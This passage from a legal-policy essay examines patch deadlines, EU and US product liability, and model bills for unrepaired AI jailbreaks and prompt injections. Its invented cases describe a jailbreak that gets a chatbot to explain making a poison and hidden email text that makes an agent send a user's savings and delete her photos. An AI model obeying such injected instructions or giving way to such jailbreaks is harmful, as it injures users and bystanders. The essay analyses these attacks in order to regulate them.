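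Engineers may object that deadlines produce brittle patches. A team with two days left will block the exact wording in the report, and an attacker will get around that with a synonym. This is a serious problem if the rule requires only that the reported attack stop working. Testing variants of the attack a month later would expose such a patch, and letting an interim limit count towards the deadline would give the team time to build a better one.

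European law could also make thorough repairs slower. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a security update may count as a "substantial modification" if it brings new risks that the original assessment did not foresee. The law treats the result as a new product, with new duties before it goes on sale. Retraining a whole model to stop one jailbreak might qualify, but retraining a separate classifier probably wouldn't, so developers would have a reason to choose the smaller repair even when the larger one was better. A system like the FDA's, which approves planned changes in advance, would help.

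The Act also requires security updates to come separately from new features where technically feasible, so that customers can accept a repair without retesting everything else. Separating the two is easy with a classifier but hard with a model, because a new model's repairs and new abilities usually come in the same set of weights.

None of the three designs suits open-weight models well. A deadline doesn't affect copies that attackers already have, and a minimum attack cost offers little protection when anyone can remove the safeguards.

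The Cyber Resilience Act does not treat the release of open-source software as a commercial activity if the developer makes no money from it. The Act gives lighter duties to stewards, which are organisations that provide sustained support for such software. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they are involved in development. The Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, so a model with public weights but secret training data may not qualify.

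The best-supported objection to legal deadlines is that they encourage overblocking, since the Fable 5 repair brought more false positives. The safest course for a company facing a deadline is to block more than it needs to, and it has little reason to loosen the block later. A rule could make emergency restrictions expire, so that the developer would have to replace a broad block with a more precise one, as Anthropic did when it revised its biology classifier, or explain why it couldn't.

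A five-person company can't staff a reporting desk at night or retrain a model it licenses from someone else. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for the most capable models largely avoid this problem by applying only to models that take enormous computing power to train. The Cyber Resilience Act covers small manufacturers too, but exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning.

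That concession on paperwork is sensible, but excusing small vendors from limiting the harm would be less so, because a five-person firm's email agent can leak as many bank statements per customer as Microsoft's. A small firm may not be able to repair the model, but by the same afternoon it can turn off the agent's permission to send email.

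## Liability for harm through a known flaw

A regulator can fine a company for failing to fix a flaw, but the fine goes to the state. Anyone the flaw harms usually has to sue for compensation, and the result depends heavily on where they live and what kind of loss they suffered.

Two invented cases show how the rules differ. In both, a researcher reports the flaw on 1 March and the company does nothing. In the first, a universal jailbreak gets a hosted chatbot to explain how to make a poison. In June a man uses the jailbreak to get these instructions and poisons his neighbour, who survives with permanent injuries. In the second, hidden text in an email can take control of an email agent. In June a thief uses this flaw to make the agent send him $4,000 of a user's savings and delete her family photographs.

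### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article on Germany's version, it doesn't matter how the provider supplies the software, so, unlike under the Cyber Resilience Act, a chatbot in a browser is covered just as an installed app is.

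A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when they decide this. Under the preamble, which the Council of the European Union published with the final text, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So a warning about jailbreaks in the terms of use would not by itself protect the developer.

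A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, which the provider of a hosted model always can. So the chatbot's developer could not use this defence on the grounds that the jailbreak was invented after launch.

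A second defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. After the report of 1 March, that would be very hard to argue. The defence concerns discovery, not repair, so it does not help that nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness. The difficulty of repair matters more to the earlier question of how much safety people may expect. Member states can drop this defence in some circumstances, and Finland's draft law does not include it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

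### What the two victims could claim

The Directive covers death and personal injury, so the poisoned neighbour's harm is of a kind that can be compensated, even if she was never a customer. If the developer is liable, the poisoner's crime does not reduce what the developer owes her.

She would have difficulty proving that the chatbot was defective. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, which includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are inattentive machine operators and children, who are very different from poisoners. Her lawyer would probably answer that the developer built its safeguards to stop such people, so the public may expect them to work reasonably well. Under the Directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. This fits a safety classifier sold as a separate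 product better than a whole chatbot.

The user of the email agent can more easily show a defect, but the Directive covers only part of her loss and excludes the losses that an email agent seems most likely to cause. She can claim for the photographs if she kept them for private purposes and has no free way to restore them. She can't claim the $4,000, because the Directive excludes purely financial loss. It also excludes privacy infringements, so she couldn't use it to claim for a stolen bank statement, although she might have a claim under data protection law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell agents under their own brand, and mentions that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

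A court could also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance because she had switched off the agent's requests for approval.

Several rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, this second presumption could apply to a vendor that ignored its duty to remedy vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

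If the model is a defective component, the victim of a prompt injection can sue both the vendor and the model's developer, and each can be liable for the full amount. But the developer is not liable if the vendor's design caused the defect. With EchoLeak, OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft had designed the route by which the data left. Neither company could use its contract terms to limit what it owed the injured person.

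### Which products and which countries

Products already on the market when the new rules take effect stay under the old ones, which left it disputed whether software was a product. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, therefore falls under the old rules. Under the preamble, however, a substantial modification through an update counts as a new release. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the old rules should soon apply to fewer of the models in use.

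The Directive works through national laws, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 member states as having finished writing the Directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

In October, Germany's parliament passed its act implementing the directive, and Slovakia has also finished implementing it, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). In late November, the firm still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products marketed after 8 December. In a country without a retroactive rule, someone injured during the delay may have to rely on the old law.

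The EU had planned a second law on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew it in early 2025. After this year's incidents with AI agents, some politicians want to revive it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of them, the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, about how to divide responsibility among the companies involved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split. A Green member who supports such rules remarked that we never call a phone charger innovative if it explodes in someone's house.

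### Four theories in American law

The United States has no general federal law on product liability. State law governs most claims, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. A federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would classify certain AI systems as products, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises defendants. Until Congress or the states settle that question, the two victims could try four legal theories.

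The first is design defect. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. Others ask whether its risks outweighed its benefits, usually compared with a feasible safer design. Arnold & Porter expects evidence of feasible alternatives to decide many of these cases. The neighbour could point to classifiers that rival developers already run, and FAR.AI's finding that the models easiest to jailbreak lack such classifiers would help her. The developer would reply that a stricter classifier blocks harmless questions. The agent's user has an easier case, because the safer alternative is a button the user must press to approve a payment before money leaves the account.

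But American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss either. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed gambling-addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings, reasoning that New York law requires physical injury for such claims. The agent's user might have a stronger claim under contract or consumer protection law, if the vendor's terms allow one.

A failure-to-warn claim fits the injection case much better than the jailbreak case. A warning in March would have let the agent's user disconnect her bank account, but no warning to users would have reached the neighbour. The vendor might still demand proof that the agent's user would have read the warning and acted on it.

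Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand: a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose that repairing the jailbreak costs $3 million, including the cost of extra false positives, and that leaving it open creates a 0.5% chance of $1 billion in injuries from a mass poisoning. Then

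P × L = 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million,

which is more than $3 million, so it was careless not to repair it. The report of 1 March matters a great deal here, because it gave the company a reason to make the calculation.

Plaintiffs have also argued that companies that advertise their safety work take on a duty to protect users. Arnold & Porter thinks such claims depend on how specific the promise was. A published commitment to immediately mitigate certain jailbreaks is fairly specific, while a general statement about caring for users is not.

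The last theory concerns duties after the sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, supports a duty to warn of a danger that becomes known later if the danger is substantial, the seller can reach people who don't know about it, and they can act on the warning. The injection meets all three conditions, but the jailbreak fails the last two. The Restatement recognises no general duty to recall or repair, and a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly.

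These limits make sense for a toaster that left the factory ten years ago, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers. When the poisoner typed his question in June, three months after the report, those servers produced the answer. A court could reasonably treat the developer as still supplying the product. The ordinary duty of care would then apply, and the narrow rules on recalls would matter much less. American courts have not settled this question.

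### Can a failed safeguard be a malfunction?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who is helping the American Law Institute write principles on liability for AI, sees a further risk for developers in the law on manufacturing defects. American law is strictest about these defects, such as a crack in a glass bottle, and holds the maker liable even if its quality control was excellent. The current Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design, and Geistfeld argues that this definition is badly flawed when applied to AI safeguards.

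He compares AI safeguards to an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag follows that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. An AI developer usually gives its safeguard a goal instead, such as filtering harmful content, so every harmful answer that gets through departs from what the developer intended. A court that applied the definition literally would call each one a malfunction and impose strict liability, however good the safeguard was.

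Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax", because it penalises safety measures that reduce harm without eliminating it. A developer who installed no filter could still lose a design defect case, but would avoid this especially strict form of liability because there would be no filter that could fail to work as intended.

He proposes returning to an older test of whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers expected. If the developer has adequately warned consumers that safeguards sometimes fail, they don't expect perfection, so a single failure is not a malfunction.

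This would be a sensible way to treat a newly invented jailbreak. It seems less favourable to a developer that ignored a report for three months, since a consumer who knows that safeguards sometimes fail may still expect the company to deal with the failures it hears about. The test also fits bystanders poorly, because the neighbour never saw the warning or accepted the risk. European law avoids this difficulty by using what the public at large may expect as the standard.

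Developers could perhaps reduce the perfection tax by writing their specifications as rates. If a classifier is designed to block 99% of a certain kind of attack and does so, the attacks it misses are within its design. Courts might not accept this argument, but a stated rate would at least let both sides measure whether the classifier met its specification.

### The misuse defence

In most of the United States, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone misused the product in a way the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. Jailbreaking is misuse in the ordinary sense, but companies that pay people to attempt it would struggle to show that they could not have foreseen it. The defence is weaker still if someone had already reported the jailbreak to the company.

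OpenAI has used a version of this defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit in San Francisco by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer, the company argued that the teenager had bypassed its safeguards, which its terms of use forbid. His parents say ChatGPT was designed to keep users engaged and failed to end dangerous conversations. Arnold & Porter lists misuse and the circumvention of safeguards among the arguments that could limit or bar liability.

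In Raine, the person who allegedly got round the safeguards is also the person who died. The defence fits the two invented cases less well. The neighbour did not misuse anything, so the developer would have to argue that the poisoner's crime broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and her injury, which also depends largely on what the developer could foresee. The agent's user only asked for help with her email. The vendor could blame the thief, but part of the vendor's job was to protect the user from strangers' instructions.

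In the existing suit closest to the poisoning case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A jailbreak report would only partly rebut this argument, because the developer would learn from it how somebody might misuse the model, but not who would do it or when.

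None of these cases has produced a final judgment on whether a chatbot was defective:

| Case | Stage reached | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled | In May 2025 it let design and warning claims proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Pending in February 2026 | By then, nothing on duty, defect or causation |
| Florida State University suit | OpenAI sought dismissal in September 2026 | The claims and defences are only pleaded |
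| Three suits filed in October 2026 | Complaints against OpenAI | Nothing yet; the claims are only pleaded |

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced the three newest suits, which accuse OpenAI of negligence over a 15-year-old's death and harm to users' mental health.

The meaning of the *Garcia* ruling is in dispute. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, write that the court treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Arnold & Porter says the question remained open. The court had only refused to dismiss the case at an early stage, and the parties settled before it could decide whether the design was defective, so the ruling is weak support for either side's general theory.

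The ruling still matters in practice because a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal documents about tests and design decisions. Ulmer and his colleagues point out that this stage may be expensive for a company and damage its reputation even if it eventually wins. If somebody had reported the flaw, the documents would show who read the report and what they did about it.

### What device makers can and cannot be sued for

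Unlike chatbot developers, medical device makers are protected from some state-law claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval bars state claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements. Claims that enforce the federal requirements can proceed. The protection is much weaker for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble older ones, under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

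A patient with a fully approved pacemaker might therefore be unable to argue that state law required better security for its radio. This is harsh if somebody exploits the flaw, but the justification is that the FDA has already weighed the design's risks against its benefits. No federal agency approves general-purpose chatbots in this way, so their developers have a much weaker claim to similar protection.

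People also struggle to sue over flaws that nobody has exploited. In 2015 researchers remotely took control of a Jeep through its entertainment system, and owners sued the manufacturer, saying they had overpaid for vulnerable cars. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2022 because they had not produced evidence of a financial loss. Users of an agent with an unrepaired injection flaw would probably face the same obstacle until someone attacked them. The European Directive also requires actual damage. Lawsuits can't replace a duty to repair, because they usually begin after the repair was needed.

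### Two opposite bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that any US state could adopt. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Its bill would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also void contract terms that make other companies cover a developer's liability.

A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider, among other things, whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaking and prompt injection. It would also consider whether the developer had channels for reports, investigated them promptly, and updated or withdrew the model where necessary. In the hypothetical jailbreak case, the developer's failure to answer the report would be direct evidence against it. The word "reasonably" should also spare developers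 most of the burden of being held to a standard of perfection.

The bill is unusually firm on open-weight models. A developer is normally not liable if somebody else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. But this exception excludes changes that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. Since everyone in the field knows that users can strip safeguards from open weights, the developer would often remain liable for harm from models altered this way. As a result, companies under the states' jurisdiction might well stop publicly releasing the weights of the most capable models.

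Another weakness of the bill is that it would give careful developers little certainty, because neither complying with the law nor following the best current practice would be a complete defence. The bill would also apply to models released before it became law, if the harm happened afterwards.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and retreated after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

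Some limit on liability is defensible. One catastrophe could bankrupt almost any developer, and because a company can't lose more than it owns, liability beyond that point may add little deterrence. But a limit that ignored how the developer had treated known flaws would protect a company that never opened the report of a jailbreak as much as one that repaired the flaw within a week.

### Whether liability speeds repair

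Liability for injuries ought to make companies repair flaws sooner, but it might also make them avoid learning about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this is one reason some jailbreak reports go unanswered.

There is little direct evidence for either effect. SpaceXAI's silence about a weapons jailbreak could have come from fear of lawsuits, a shortage of staff or disorganisation. OpenAI's testimony for SB 3444 suggests that large companies take liability seriously, but it doesn't show how they handle reports. Arnold & Porter advises its clients to record why they made safety decisions, because a good explanation helps in court. That is some evidence against the idea that liability makes companies afraid to keep records, though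 the advice is easier to follow when the decision was defensible.

The two effects can appear together in the earlier example, where repairing the jailbreak costs $3 million and leaving it open causes $5 million of harm on average. The developer, however, will compare the $3 million with what it expects to pay in court. If victims can trace the harm to the model and win only 10% of the time, the expected payment is $0.5 million. If a record of the March report raises their chance to 30%, the expected payment rises to $1.5 million, which is still less than the cost of the repair, so the developer spends least by making no repair and keeping no record.

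The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and similar records for six years, and would let courts assume the worst about missing ones. This should make it unwise to lose the report. The European rule is weaker here, because a company can disclose only the evidence it has. But even with complete records, the developer in this example would save money by leaving the jailbreak open. Victims would need to win more than 60% of the time before liability alone made the repair worthwhile. (The numbers are invented, but harm from a jailbreak really is hard to trace.)

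In the injection case, by contrast, the user of the email agent will soon notice that her money is gone, and the agent's logs may show why. Liability could work well here if the law let her recover the $4,000. Extending product liability to direct financial losses caused by agents would probably do more to get injection flaws repaired than harsher penalties for losses already covered.

### Protection for prompt repair

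Lawmakers could also reward companies that act quickly. Existing law already removes some of the legal risk of fixing a flaw. A US federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, although California's courts don't apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims. Under the European Directive, a better update does not by itself prove that the previous version was defective.

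These rules leave a gap that matters for AI. Suppose the chatbot's developer had blocked the reported jailbreak in April, and the poisoner had found a variant in June. The federal rule would not cover the April repair, because it came before the injury, so the neighbour's lawyer could use the repair to show that the developer knew about the weakness. A developer that had done nothing in April would be worse off in a fair trial, but a legal department may still worry that any repair could later be used as evidence against the company.

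Complete immunity for developers would go too far because innocent people would have to pay for their own injuries. A state could instead presume that a developer took reasonable care if the developer acknowledged the report, limited the harm within days and, by a set date, passed an outside test on variants of the attack. The presumption could also rule out punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Plaintiffs could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the developer had underrated the flaw's severity.

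This presumption works only where liability depends on fault. The European Directive makes manufacturers pay however careful they were, and forbids member states to offer claimants less protection, so a European government could not add the presumption to claims under the Directive. In the United States, it would probably suit injections and ordinary jailbreaks best. For jailbreaks that help with mass poisoning, developers should perhaps also have to carry insurance, so that hundreds of victims are not left without compensation when a careful repair fails.
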